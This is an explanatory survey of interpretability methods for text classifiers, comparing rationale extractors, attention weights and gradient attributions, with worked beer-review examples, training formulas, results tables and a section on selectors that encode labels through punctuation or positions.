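# Rationale Extractors, Attention Layers and Gradient Explanations Compared

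## What the three kinds of explanation are and where each one intervenes

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a prediction through a long series of calculations. The numbers that control these calculations are called parameters. Developers train the network by running it on examples with known answers and adjusting the parameters until its predictions are close to those answers. A large network has billions of parameters, and people can interpret hardly any of them, so explanation methods try to provide reasons for the network's predictions. Many of these methods use attribution, which gives each part of the input a score meant to measure how much it mattered to the output.

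Three kinds of method have shaped how researchers explain the predictions of text models. Rationale extractors add a second model that selects some of the words and passes only those to the model that predicts. Attention explanations read the weights that a layer inside the network uses to average over the words. Gradient explanations leave the network as it is and calculate how quickly its output would change if the input changed very slightly. Researchers developed all three between 2013 and 2016, on networks far smaller than current language models, and still use them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists gradients and attention weights among the current ways of scoring words, and cites recent versions for models that generate text.

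### From words to a prediction

The classifiers that Jain and Wallace (2019) studied in *Attention is not Explanation* process text in the usual way. They first split it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. An encoder combines each embedding with information from the surrounding text to produce a hidden state for each position, which is a list of numbers representing the token in its context. An attention layer averages the hidden states into one list, giving some positions more weight than others. The output layer converts that average into logits, one score for each possible class, and a final formula turns the logits into probabilities. If the logit for "high" is 2 and the logit for "low" is 0, the probabilities are about 88% and 12%, and the prediction is "high". Most language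 models work in much the same way, except that the classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary and the prediction is the next token.

Encoders come in two main designs, recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network processes the text in order and computes each hidden state from the current token and the previous hidden state. Many systems run one recurrent network forwards and another backwards and join their states, so that every position carries information from both sides. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio did this in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each of its layers relates all positions to one another at once, so the number of sequential steps does not depend on the length of the text. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers.

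In both designs, the hidden state at one position also carries information about other words. If a text begins "golden colour", the state at "colour" will usually contain something about "golden". This complicates any explanation that refers to hidden states but that readers take to be about words.

### One review, three answers

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the first rationale extractor for beer reviews, whose writers had scored the look, the smell and other aspects of each beer separately. Their network predicted the scores as numbers, but two classes, high and low, are easier to follow. Take the review "golden colour, stale smell", and suppose that a classifier rates the beer's look as high. The three families might return something like this (the figures are illustrative):

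| Token | Rationale | Attention weight | Size of input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| golden | kept | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| colour | kept | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| , | dropped | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| stale | dropped | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| smell | dropped | 0.08 | 0.1 |

The rationale is a yes or no for each word. One model, the selector, selected "golden colour", and a second model, the predictor, predicted "high" from those words alone. Lei and colleagues wanted the selection to be short but sufficient for nearly the same prediction as the whole text. They trained the selector using only the scores, without labels showing which words were right.

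Attention weights are the weights in an average of hidden states, so they sum to one. The hidden state at "golden" had a weight of 0.5, and the one at the comma had a weight of 0.05. Because the weights are never negative, the 0.12 on "stale" doesn't show whether that word raised or lowered the score for "high". It also doesn't show whether the word affected the score at all.

Gradient explanations measure how sensitive a class's score is to small changes in the input. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applied a method from image recognition to text, differentiating the class's score with respect to every number in every word's embedding. The paper's embeddings for sentiment analysis had 60 numbers each, so five tokens would yield 300 derivatives, which then have to be reduced to one figure per token. The 0.9 for "golden" means that the score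 for "high" responds strongly to slight changes in that word's embedding. It does not give the score that the review would have received without the word. The figures also don't add up to a fixed total, as attention weights do.

The families also make very different demands on whoever wants the explanation:

| Family | What it changes | When it acts | What access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale extractor | Architecture and training: a selector goes in front of the predictor, and the two learn together | Before the prediction | Control over training |
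| Attention | Nothing, if the network already has an attention layer; otherwise architecture and training | During the prediction | The weights inside the running model |
| Gradient | Nothing | After the prediction | The model's parameters, or a tool that returns its gradients |

The bottom row shows much of what made gradients appealing early on. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained an image classifier on 1.2 million photographs in the ordinary way, then used a single backward pass to find the pixels with the most influence on a class score. Training uses the same computation to adjust parameters, but here the parameters stayed fixed. A rationale extractor, by contrast, has to be planned for from the start of training. Gradients and attention weights require less, but they still need access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces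 to closed models often don't provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) treats both as unavailable through such interfaces.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. Many papers conflated the two, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that this was dangerous.

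In the beer review, a faithful explanation could differ from a convincing one. Suppose that reviewers who admired a beer's look tended to write in clipped phrases with commas, and the classifier learned to base its score on the comma. An explanation that marks the comma is then faithful, although most readers would take it for a bug. An explanation that marks "golden colour" would satisfy nearly everyone, but it is false. A false explanation that convinces readers is worse than a faithful one that doesn't. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

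So neither people's opinion of an explanation nor its usefulness to them can establish that it is faithful. In a thought experiment from the same paper, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they rely on the model when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Sun therefore treats utility, how much an explanation helps people with their task, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

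Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires experiments on the model. Li and colleagues ran a small one on the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In a simple recurrent network, the derivatives were large for the second clause and small for the first. Yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative, and when the researchers gave it only the second clause, it confidently labelled that clause positive. The first clause must therefore have decided the classification, despite its small derivatives.

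Tests of this sort are indirect, because nobody can observe a model's decision process and compare the explanation with it. Sun describes validating faithfulness as a still-open problem. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, because any explanation simple enough to read leaves something out and will always be wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, instead of looking for one that is faithful everywhere.

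### Post hoc and built-in explanations

A post hoc explanation is computed for a model that was trained without regard to being explained. Gradients are a clear example. A built-in explanation, also called "intrinsic" or "inherent", comes from a part of the model designed to provide it. The clear example is the select-then-predict model, in which a selector chooses the rationale and a predictor then receives only that rationale.

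Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe two schools of thought behind these terms. One holds that people can explain only models designed to be explained. The other holds that explaining ordinary models is hard but possible. The paper also cautions that "built-in" often describes only part of a model. People can inspect every part of a decision tree, but a network with an attention layer still contains an encoder that is as opaque as any other.

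Attention is the borderline case because it was introduced to make translation more accurate, not to explain it. Earlier translation networks had to encode a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers, and their quality dropped steeply on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues instead had the network form a new weighted average over the source sentence for each word of the translation. For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. They also plotted the weights and found that they matched words across the two languages sensibly. For "European Economic Area", the weights went first to "Area", for the French "zone", and then back through the adjectives. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability only as a "side benefit" of their design. By 2019, Jain and Wallace reported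 that claims that attention makes models transparent were common in the literature.

Authors still classify attention differently. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, group attention with extracted rationales as methods that learn jointly with the model, and classify gradients as post hoc. *T-MoXAI* (September 2026) counts attention as intrinsic, while *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (September 2026) counts it as post hoc. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies "intrinsic" more broadly, to any method that draws on a model's internal state, including gradients. If methods are classified by their designers' purpose, attention explanations are usually post hoc, because the attention layer is built into the model to improve its predictions rather than to explain them.

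Rationales can also be extracted from an ordinary classifier after it has been trained. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) uses the classifier's gradients to search for a mask that leaves as little text visible as possible, while the visible part still scores high for the class and the hidden part scores low. This produces a rationale made of connected passages, without a selector or special training. A reader therefore cannot tell from a highlighted phrase alone whether the predictor had access to the rest of the text.

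### Why anyone would alter a model

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that post hoc analysis has long been the default. It is convenient because it works on models that already exist, but it can depend on properties that ordinary training does not reward. A network that predicts beer scores, for example, learns by reducing the gap between its predictions and the reviewers' scores. If two such networks make identical predictions on every training review, but one relies on "golden" and the other on the comma, their errors are the same and training favours neither. Training also does not reward hidden states that carry information only about their own words, or reasonable behaviour when a word is missing. It therefore does not ensure that an explanation that depends on these properties is true.

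Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) base their case against post hoc methods on this point in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They note that a gradient measures the response to a tiny change, while people usually want to know the effect of removing a word. The two agree if the network is almost linear over that distance, but ordinary training does not encourage this, and users may be unable to check it. The team works at Guide Labs and has trained a language model of the kind it recommends, so it has a stake in the conclusion. The premise is still sound. Post hoc explanations can happen to be accurate, as the team concedes, but someone has to test them.

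The same goes for altered models. Jacovi and Goldberg treat inherent interpretability as a claim until tests support it, and they cite attention as a case where tests raised doubts. The design of a select-then-predict model guarantees that the predictor received only the selected words, but it doesn't explain why the selector, which is itself a neural network, chose them.

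## Rationale extraction: predicting from selected words only

Lei and colleagues called their selector the generator and their predictor the encoder, but later papers use other names. Without labels showing which words to select, the two networks have to find a useful selection by trial and error. Much of the research since 2016 has aimed to make that search more reliable.

### From a review to a cost

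The selector processes the review with two recurrent networks, one running forwards and one backwards, and computes a probability of selection for each word. For "golden colour stale smell", these probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. A random draw then decides whether to keep each word, producing a mask of ones and zeros. The mask 1100, which keeps the first two words, has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 52%. The mask 1001, which keeps the first and last words, has a probability of about 1.4%. In a second version of the selector, each draw also depends on the previous draws, so the selector can learn to pick whole phrases.

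The predictor, another recurrent network, receives only the words that the mask keeps and returns a score between 0 and 1. The cost of the result has three parts:

cost = (prediction − target)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected)

The squared error rewards a selection that is sufficient for an accurate prediction. The second part favours short selections, and the third favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. Take a target of 0.9, with λ₁ = 0.02 and λ₂ = 0.01, and some invented predictions:

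| Mask | Words kept | Prediction | Squared error | Length penalty | Switch penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | golden colour | 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0525 |
| 1001 | golden smell | 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0625 |
| 1111 | all four | 0.88 | 0.0004 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.0804 |

The full review gives the best prediction and has the highest penalty. The first two masks predict equally well, but 1001 has a higher penalty because it switches between 1 and 0 twice.

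The outcome depends heavily on the two weights. "Golden" alone would incur only 0.03 in penalties, so it would beat "golden colour" if the predictor's score from that one word was above 0.75. An empty selection incurs no penalties and would win if the predictor guessed above about 0.67 without seeing any words. The selector learns to choose nothing if the weights are too high and has little reason to leave anything out if they are too low. For real reviews, which averaged 145 words, Lei and colleagues tried λ₁ values between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁.

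### Why the mask blocks ordinary training

Networks normally learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to calculate how a slight change in each parameter would affect it. This calculation fails at the mask. If the selector raises the probability of selecting "stale" from 0.20 to 0.21, the drawn mask almost always stays the same, and so does the loss. When the mask does change, the loss jumps. The derivative is therefore zero or undefined, so it can't be used to work out how to improve the selector.

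The average cost over all possible masks does change smoothly, because each mask counts in proportion to its probability. Four words allow only 16 masks, but 145 words allow more than 10⁴³, far too many to add up. Lei and colleagues estimated the average from a few random draws instead, using this identity:

gradient of the average cost = average over drawn masks of (cost of the mask × gradient of the log of its probability)

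The right-hand side can be computed without differentiating the mask, because the cost is a number and the log of the mask's probability is a smooth function of the selector's parameters. Each training step pushes down the probability of the masks drawn, and pushes harder on higher-cost masks. In the example, a draw of 1111 is weighted about one and a half times as heavily as a draw of 1100. Since the probabilities sum to one, low-cost masks gain probability over many draws. The predictor is easier to train because, for any given mask, it is a standard network with an ordinary gradient.

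This training method, called REINFORCE, comes from reinforcement learning. Its updates are correct on average but noisy. For example, a step based on a single draw of 1100 makes that mask less likely, even though it has the lowest loss of the three.

### Agreement with the annotators

About 1,000 beer reviews had annotations showing which sentences discussed which aspect of the beer. Lei and colleagues kept these for testing and measured precision, the share of selected words in sentences about the right aspect. They compared their selector with an attention model, taking its highest-weighted words, and with a linear model that scored single words and word pairs. They adjusted all three to select similar amounts of text, 13% or 14% of the words for look and 7% for the other two aspects.

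| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention model | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector and predictor | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

These results are striking for a selector trained without annotated sentences, but the training data had been made easier. Reviewers who like a beer's look tend to like its smell too, and the average correlation between aspects was 63.5%, so a model can predict the score for look quite well from a sentence about smell. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews chosen to weaken these correlations. Precision also measures plausibility, meaning whether the selected words come from sentences that people consider relevant. It doesn't measure whether the selection is complete or which of the words affected the prediction.

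### What the design guarantees

The argument that rationale extractors are faithful is based on their structure. For a given mask, unselected words cannot affect the predictor, an advantage that Yu, Zhang and colleagues call "certification of exclusion" in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. If "fresh" replaces the unselected word "stale" and the mask remains 1100, the prediction stays the same, however complicated the predictor is.

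The guarantee does not cover the selector, which reads every word. Replacing "stale" with "fresh" might lead the selector to choose a different mask, and the prediction could then change because of a word that never reached the predictor. The predictor can also ignore some of the words it receives, so a rationale shows only which words it could have used. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that the selected features are the ones actually used for the prediction.

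Where the mask is applied in the network also matters. Dai and Goebel, who use transformers, replace the embeddings of unselected words with zeros before the predictor's encoder runs. If they masked hidden states instead, the state at "colour" could still carry information about "stale" to the predictor. Even with masked embeddings, the predictor receives the positions of the selected words, and the choice of words can itself encode the label. This failure is known as collusion, and the exclusion guarantee does not prevent it.

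### Masks that gradients can pass through

Because REINFORCE is noisy, researchers looked for masks that would allow backpropagation. *MIL-BERT* (2026), which presents a select-then-predict model for long documents, describes REINFORCE as the standard workaround before the Gumbel-softmax method became popular.

The Gumbel-softmax separates the randomness from the selector's output. The selector gives each word a score, and the mask value is a smooth function of that score and a separate random noise value. For "colour", which has a selection probability of 0.8, the score is the logarithm of 0.8/0.2, about 1.39. If the noise is −0.5, the sum is 0.89. The method divides this sum by a temperature setting and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. A temperature of 5 gives 0.54, a temperature of 1 gives 0.71, and a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.9999. With the noise held fixed, a slightly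 higher score produces a slightly higher mask value, so the derivative exists and backpropagation can continue into the selector.

High temperatures give steadier gradients but leave words partly visible. Dai and Goebel start training at a temperature of 5 and gradually lower it to 0.1. They also round every mask value to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives the text, then calculate gradients as if the rounding had not happened. This shortcut, called the straight-through estimator, preserves the exclusion guarantee but makes the gradient approximate.

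Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, introduced HardKuma, a method that produces exact zeros and ones without rounding. For each word, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 from a distribution whose shape the selector controls for that word. It stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A draw of 0.04 is stretched to −0.05 and clipped to 0, while a draw of 0.56 is stretched to 0.57 and needs no clipping. With the paper's example distribution, about 16% of draws end at exactly 0 and 21% at exactly 1. The remaining words get through in weakened form, and the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Bastings and colleagues therefore counted every word with a nonzero mask value as selected.

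A formula gives the probability of an exact zero, so the expected length of the rationale is also a smooth function of the selector's parameters. This let Bastings and colleagues set a target amount of text and have training adjust the penalty weights to meet it. Lei and colleagues had to search for weights by hand. On the beer reviews, HardKuma reached a precision of 98.1% for look, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate while selecting the same amounts of text as before. The gain was largest for palate, where the team's reimplementation of the 2016 model had reached 80.5%.

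### How the selector and predictor can trap each other

Better gradients do not solve a more basic training problem. The selector learns which words to choose only from how well the predictor does with them, and the predictor learns only from words the selector has chosen. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem and find it worse when the networks are small. Yu and colleagues showed in 2021 that it can leave both networks stuck with a poor selection of words, which they named interlocking.

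Their example has two sentences, of which the selector must pick one. The first is more informative, but early in training the selector happens to favour the second, and the predictor adapts to it. The losses might look like this (lower is better):

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

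The selector and predictor are now at the bottom right, with a loss of 2. If only the selector switches, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor has not been trained on the first sentence. If only the predictor switches, the loss rises to 20. They can reach the lowest loss, 1, only if both switch together.

Yu and colleagues proved that this is a general property of the training objective. If the predictor always adapts fully to the selector, the loss is a concave function of the selection probabilities, meaning it bulges upwards in the middle and has its low points at the edges. This is because the average loss for any single predictor is a straight-line function of those probabilities. A fully adapted predictor always gives the lowest of these lines, and the lower edge of a set of straight lines can only bend downwards. If the two predictors in the table were the only ones available,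 the loss would be 2 when the selector always picked the second sentence. It would rise to 7.3 when the selector picked the first sentence two-thirds of the time, and fall to 1 only when it always picked the first. Training that lowers the loss in small steps will therefore not move the selector from the second sentence to the first.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, A2R (attention-to-rationale), adds a second predictor during training. It receives the whole text, with each part weighted by the selector's probabilities, so it gets some training on sentences that the selector rarely picks. The selector learns from this second predictor, and an extra penalty keeps the two predictors' outputs close. After training, they discard the second predictor and keep the one that receives only the selected text, which preserves the exclusion guarantee.

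Yu and colleagues tested the remedy by provoking interlocking on purpose. The first sentence of a beer review usually describes the beer's look, so it is rarely the right rationale for palate. They trained the predictor on first sentences alone before starting normal training for palate. After 10 rounds of first-sentence training, the original type of model still selected the first sentence in 63.9% of test reviews, against 27.5% for A2R. After 20 rounds both failed, selecting it in 100% and 97% of reviews respectively. A version trained only through the attention-based predictor, which in theory should not interlock, also failed. Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictor's gradients had by then become too small for it to recover.

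A second test gives more reason to doubt accuracy as a check on a model. The team put a comma or a full stop at the start of each review, chosen to match the label 80% of the time. For palate, the original model then selected the first sentence of every review. Its predictions were still 82.0% accurate, compared with 83.6% for A2R, but it almost never selected the right text. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of annotated words found, was 0.6 out of 100, compared with 43.5 for A2R.

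On unaltered reviews, the gains from A2R were smaller. F1 rose from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate and from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell. It barely changed for look, where the team had seen no interlocking.

A selector that escapes the trap may still produce an incomplete rationale. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review containing both "The food is very delicious" and "and I like it very much". Either phrase is enough to predict a positive label, so once the selector has found one, adding the other barely lowers the error. Similarly, a selection of 80% relevant words and 20% noise may already predict well, in which case training does little to replace the noise. Liu and colleagues confirmed this pattern on real reviews and proposed a different training signal, based on how strongly the predictor's internal representation responds to the selected words.

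### Training the parts separately

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full text and score every word with some attribution method, such as attention weights or gradients.
2. Turn the scores into a rationale by a fixed rule, for example by keeping the highest-scoring 20% of the words or the best unbroken passage of that length. A further model can also learn to make this selection.
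3. Train a new classifier that receives only the rationales, in training and in use.

The scores in FRESH's first step don't have to be faithful. Even if they completely misrepresent the first classifier, the final classifier still receives only the rationale. Because the final classifier never influences the selection, interlocking cannot arise, but the classifier also cannot correct a bad selection.

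Separate training was also much more stable. Jain and colleagues ran the 2016 method on a set of film review sentences with five random starting points, and its F1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, while the attention version of FRESH stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. They also found that both the 2016 method and HardKuma tended to end up selecting every word or none.

People then classified 100 film reviews from the rationales alone. They were right 92% of the time with unbroken passages chosen by FRESH, and 84% of the time with random passages of the same length. When evidence runs all through a text, almost any selection is sufficient, so an accurate prediction from a rationale is weak evidence that the selector found anything special. On questions about short reading passages, accuracy was 69% with FRESH's selections, 65% with random ones, and 87% with passages chosen by human annotators.

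### The accuracy lost

Hiding most of a text from the predictor usually makes its predictions worse. Jain and colleagues ran the broadest early comparison, rebuilding all methods on BERT, a transformer that was then standard for classification. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes, and each column gives results for the better of two ways of selecting words.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | Method of Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH |
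|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Clinical trial results | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | not reported | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

FRESH lost between 1 and 9 points compared with using the full text, and the 2016 method lost between 2 and 20. On the clinical trials, both methods used a tenth of the text, but FRESH lost 5 points and the 2016 method lost 20. Most of the 2016 method's loss there must therefore come from poor selection and difficult training.

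The HardKuma column probably understates the method's performance. Jain and colleagues cut its rationales to a fixed size at test time to make lengths comparable, and they note that zeroed embeddings may work poorly with transformers. The original HardKuma experiments used recurrent networks and included a harder, five-class version of the film sentence task. On that task, HardKuma reached 45.8% accuracy with about 40% of the text. The full-text model reached 47.4%, and a model trained with REINFORCE reached 42.2%.

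Later work has found similar losses. *UNIREX* (2021) tested FRESH and A2R on five datasets and found that both scored high on faithfulness but low on the task itself. It attributes the low task scores to the predictor lacking the full input and to the difficulty of training the two parts together. The paper proposes a rival method, but this explanation is hard to dispute. Dai and Goebel address the training difficulty by having a small selector and predictor imitate the selections and predictions of a larger pair. They report that this significantly improved accuracy on film reviews and two image datasets. *MIL-BERT* offers performance guarantees, but only for selectors that leave their own selection unchanged when run on it again.

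Using only the selected words can also improve results. Lei and colleagues applied their model to a technical help forum to find earlier questions similar to a new one. Ranking by the full text of the question scored 53.0 on a 100-point measure, and ranking by a rationale with 11.6% of the words scored 54.6. The questions were long and full of irrelevant detail, so removing most of the text helped slightly. Ranking by the questions' titles, which people had written as summaries, scored 60.0.

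### Selectors for a model that stays frozen

All the models described so far explain their own predictions. Liu and colleagues call this approach "data-centric" because the selector and predictor together learn which parts of a text are associated with a label, without involving any other model. Explaining how an existing classifier works requires a different method.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, used nearly the same architecture for this purpose. Their method, L2X, keeps the existing model frozen and trains two new networks. A selector picks a fixed number of words, and a second network tries to reproduce the frozen model's output from those words. To score the match, L2X multiplies the logarithm of the second network's probability for each class by the frozen model's probability for that class, then adds the results. Training raises this score. For example,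 if the frozen model gives "high" a probability of 0.88, and the second network gives it 0.80 from "golden colour" but only 0.30 from "stale smell", the scores are −0.39 and −1.10, so "golden colour" is the better selection.

To choose, say, ten words during training, L2X's selector makes ten Gumbel-softmax draws over the whole text and takes the highest value at each position across the draws. Two draws can land on the same word, so the selection contains at most ten words. After training, L2X drops the randomness and returns the ten highest-scoring words.

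*Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) shows that L2X differs only slightly in form from ordinary rationale extraction. Both fit a selector and a predictor to a set of answers, which are the true labels in ordinary rationale extraction and come from the frozen classifier in L2X. L2X can therefore learn from unlabelled text, and it needs only the classifier's output probabilities, not its parameters or any control over its training. After training, each explanation takes a single pass through the selector, while several rival methods that also use only outputs need thousands of runs of the classifier.

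Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a film review classifier, with reviews averaging 231 words. When they gave the classifier only the ten selected words, its prediction agreed with its own full-text prediction 90.8% of the time. This agreement does not guarantee that the selected words explain the full-text prediction, because the classifier had read the whole review and may have relied on other words. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) adds that L2X's second network is in effect a surrogate for the original classifier. L2X can be interpreted as finding the most informative words only if that surrogate correctly estimates what the selected words imply about the original's output.

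Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, propose a method between the two. They train one transformer both to classify the full text and to produce a mask for each class. The model then runs again on the selected words alone, which should give the same prediction, and on the text without them, which should not. These two runs train only the mask, while the classifier learns from complete texts. This avoids interlocking and should avoid the loss of accuracy, but it also means that every word can affect the prediction, so experiments are again needed to test whether the mask is faithful.

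## How a selected rationale can conceal the real decision

Suppose 100 reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative, each contain a full stop and a comma. A selector passes the predictor only a full stop from each positive review and only a comma from each negative one. The predictor learns that a full stop means "positive" and a comma means "negative", and then classifies every review correctly. It receives no other part of the review, so the exclusion guarantee holds. Yet neither mark has anything to do with sentiment. The selector could pick the right mark only by determining the sentiment from the whole review, so the rationale omits all the words that determined the prediction.

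The selected words therefore may not be the reason for the prediction, even though the predictor saw nothing else. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) used full stops and commas to illustrate this form of collusion, which they named degeneration. They also found it in trained models, one of which selected only ". looks", "no" and "no" from a review that compared a beer to swamp water.

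The original training objective doesn't discourage collusion, and its penalties even favour it, because a code can be very short. With the penalty weights from the "golden colour" example, selecting a full stop at the end of a review adds a penalty of 0.03, compared with 0.05 for selecting "golden colour".

### Codes, defaults and hidden decisions

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe several ways a rationale can encode the label in a form readers would not expect. They call such rationales Trojan explanations.

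A selector can encode the label in the positions of the words it keeps. If it keeps words near the beginning of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones, the predictor can classify reviews by position and ignore the words. The selector can also encode the label in an arbitrary feature of the selected tokens, such as the type of punctuation, the number of capital letters or the distance between two dashes. Or one class can serve as the default. A selector might keep praise from positive reviews and neutral words from all the others, so that the predictor outputs "negative" whenever the rationale contains no praise, even though nothing in the rationale is negative.

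A rationale can mislead even when the predictor reads it in the normal way. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review in the training data than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases like "not disappointed", and that the selector has learned to imitate highlights chosen by people, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector then classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which predicts "negative". If the film were about Hawaii, the prediction would be positive. Because the selector passes "disappointed" to the predictor only after classifying a review as negative, the word predicts the label as reliably as "Iran" does. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

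Hidden decisions matter to anyone who wants to contest a prediction. In another of their examples, two models rate a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One selector passes on only the word "nice", and the other passes on something like a summary. A reader cannot tell from "nice" whether the holder's sturdiness affected the decision, because the selector may have used any part of the review to choose that word.

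All these rationales count as faithful by the usual standard, because the selected text was provably the predictor's only input. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that this standard is incomplete, and that a rationale must also work in the way its readers assume.

### Traces of a code in trained models

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real models could use such codes by training a separate network to predict a model's decisions from its masks alone, that is, from the pattern of kept and dropped positions without the words. In a second test, the network received only simple counts from the selected text, such as the numbers of commas, full stops and capital letters. For comparison, they also tried the same counts from the full text. The table shows how often the network predicted the decision correctly for the model of Lei and colleagues and for FRESH, whose selector and predictor are trained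 separately.

| Information available | Film reviews | News topics | Electronics reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Mask, 2016 model | 69.1% | 41.4% | 60.8% |
| Mask, FRESH | 54.2% | 35.4% | 58.4% |
| Counts from the full text | 51.2% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Counts from the rationale, 2016 model | 57.8% | 46.8% | 60.4% |
| Counts from the rationale, FRESH | 52.5% | 43.3% | 57.7% |

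The masks were informative in all three tasks, though on a fourth, about clinical trials, the 2016 model's masks did no better than chance. Jacovi and Goldberg stress that these results do not prove that the predictor uses the mask, only that nothing guarantees it doesn't. The masks may also be informative for innocent reasons, since they reveal the review's length and the positions of the selected words, and reviewers may put praise and criticism in different places. The counts of punctuation and capitals allow a fairer comparison, because the full-text figures show how informative they were before any selection. Selection made them more informative every time, but only by about 1 to 7 percentage points.

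Yu, Chang and colleagues produced a much clearer case. They had a classifier predict the label from the full text, then gave that label to the selector before it chose any words. On reviews that discussed only a beer's appearance, the predictor was 87.0% accurate from about eight words per review, almost the same as with the full text (87.1%). But a separate network that read only the unselected words was 85.8% accurate, compared with 83.1% when the researchers removed a similar number of words at random. The selector had therefore removed less of the sentiment than a random choice would have, so by far the most likely explanation for the predictor's accuracy is that the selector's choice of words encoded the label.

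### How selection creates a correlation

A code needs a link between the selected mark and the label, and the original reviews contain no such link. In the 100 reviews, let Y be the label, Z the selected mark and g the selector. Every review contains a full stop, so its presence does not change the odds. But the selector passes on a full stop from only 50 reviews, all of them positive:

P(Y = positive | the review contains a full stop) = 50/100 = 0.5

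P(Y = positive | Z = full stop, g) = 50/50 = 1

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) traces collusion to the predictor learning from one particular selector's choices, which earlier work treated as if they reflected the data alone. A pattern can be independent of the label in the data but still depend on it given the selector, because the selector processes the whole review before it chooses.

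The link can begin by accident. Suppose that an untrained selector happens to pick the full stop in 30 positive and 20 negative reviews, and the comma in the rest. Since 60% of the reviews with a selected full stop are positive, the predictor starts to favour "positive" when it receives one. This makes the full stop a slightly better choice for positive reviews, so the selector picks it more often there, and the link grows stronger.

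Correlations already in the data, such as those between the scores for different aspects of a beer, are a separate problem. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) weakens such correlations by adding rewritten reviews with the opposite label, training a new selector on the enlarged dataset and repeating the process. Balancing the data would not prevent the full stop code, because full stops are already equally common in both classes.

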